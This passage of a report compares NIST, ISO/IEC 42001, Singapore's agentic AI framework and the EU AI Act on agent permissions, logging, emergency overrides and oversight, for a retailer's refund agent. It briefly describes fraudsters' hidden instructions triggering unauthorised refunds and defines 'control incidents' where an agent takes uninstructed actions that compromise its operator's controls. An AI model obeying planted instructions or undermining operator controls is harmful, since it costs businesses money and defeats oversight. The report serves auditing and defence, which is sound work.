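### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST has published a lot about agents in 2026, but none of it binds the retailer. Its newer documents use "super intelligence" (SI) where older ones use "AI", because a September 29 executive order requires federal agencies to use the new term.

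In their February paper, Booth and colleagues mostly ask questions for a planned project on agents' identity and authorisation, including how to trace an agent's action back to a person's authorisation and whether policies can change when an agent gains new tools. They don't mention policy reviews, emergency overrides or expiry dates for permissions. The paper drew about 650 responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. In that article, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo says standards are normally much more mature when his centre starts such work.

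The August post warns that reflexive approvals undermine accountability, so a log entry that reads "approved by a supervisor" proves little by itself. The retailer should also record what the supervisor saw and how long the decision took.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published in October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for minimal, temporary and revocable access and a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter. The article doesn't mention policy reviews or emergency grants. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully satisfy every principle. A practice guide is planned, but in November NCCoE was still asking for comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

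NIST's control overlays are at an even earlier stage. An overlay adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general security catalogue, to a particular kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. The page has no draft of either, only an outline for predictive AI. Federal agencies must use the catalogue, and companies may. It already has controls for protecting logs, reviewing privileges and removing emergency accounts, which the retailer can apply now.

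A fourth document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), covers incidents. This voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. Its ten practices include retaining evidence and securing the monitoring systems. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that activity should start or resume only when leadership is satisfied, so the record should show who made that decision.

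The document defines a "control incident" as a significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's controls. An unauthorised payment can qualify, but the agencies count an action caused by an attacker's hidden instructions as instructed. The January refunds would therefore fall outside the definition, because a message from fraudsters triggered them. To determine whether an action was instructed, investigators need the messages the agent read as well as the calls it made.

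### ISO, Singapore and the EU

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a voluntary standard for managing AI within an organisation. Companies can have an outside body certify that they follow it. The standard calls for internal audits, and for event logs at least while an AI system is in use. It leaves the details of an agent's permissions to the organisation.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is also voluntary. Its four main recommendations are to limit an agent's powers in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help users act responsibly. The second recommendation includes human approval at important checkpoints.

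The EU AI Act is law. Its detailed duties on logging and human oversight apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The refund agent probably isn't one of them, but a retailer that used an agent for hiring would have to comply:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life.
- Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use such systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
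- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, overrule its output and stop it safely.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, in force since July 2026, delayed them until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Papers written before the change, including the one by Kaptein and colleagues, give the old date of August 2026.

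The table shows the closest each text comes to three of the controls a permission policy needs.

| Text | Policy review | Emergency override | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law) | Regular review of the risk management system | A person can overrule or stop the system | No end dates for permissions |
| SP 800-53 (binding on US federal agencies) | Periodic review of privileges | Controls on emergency accounts | Automatic removal of temporary and emergency accounts |
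| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Planned reviews of the organisation's AI policy | No procedure for emergency grants | No end dates for permissions |
| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | Not in its four main recommendations | Not in its four main recommendations | Not in its four main recommendations |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's practices (voluntary) | Not among the ten headings | Shutting down undesired activity, but not widening access | Not among the ten headings |

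Some terms in these documents can mislead an auditor because they resemble the terms used for agent permissions. The "AI policy" in ISO/IEC 42001 is a company's general statement about how it uses AI, so managers could review it every year without opening the refund agent's rules. Overriding a system under the EU AI Act means rejecting its output, which is unrelated to giving an agent more access in an emergency. A retailer that removes an emergency account, as SP 800-53 requires of agencies, may still have the emergency rule in its agent's permission policy.
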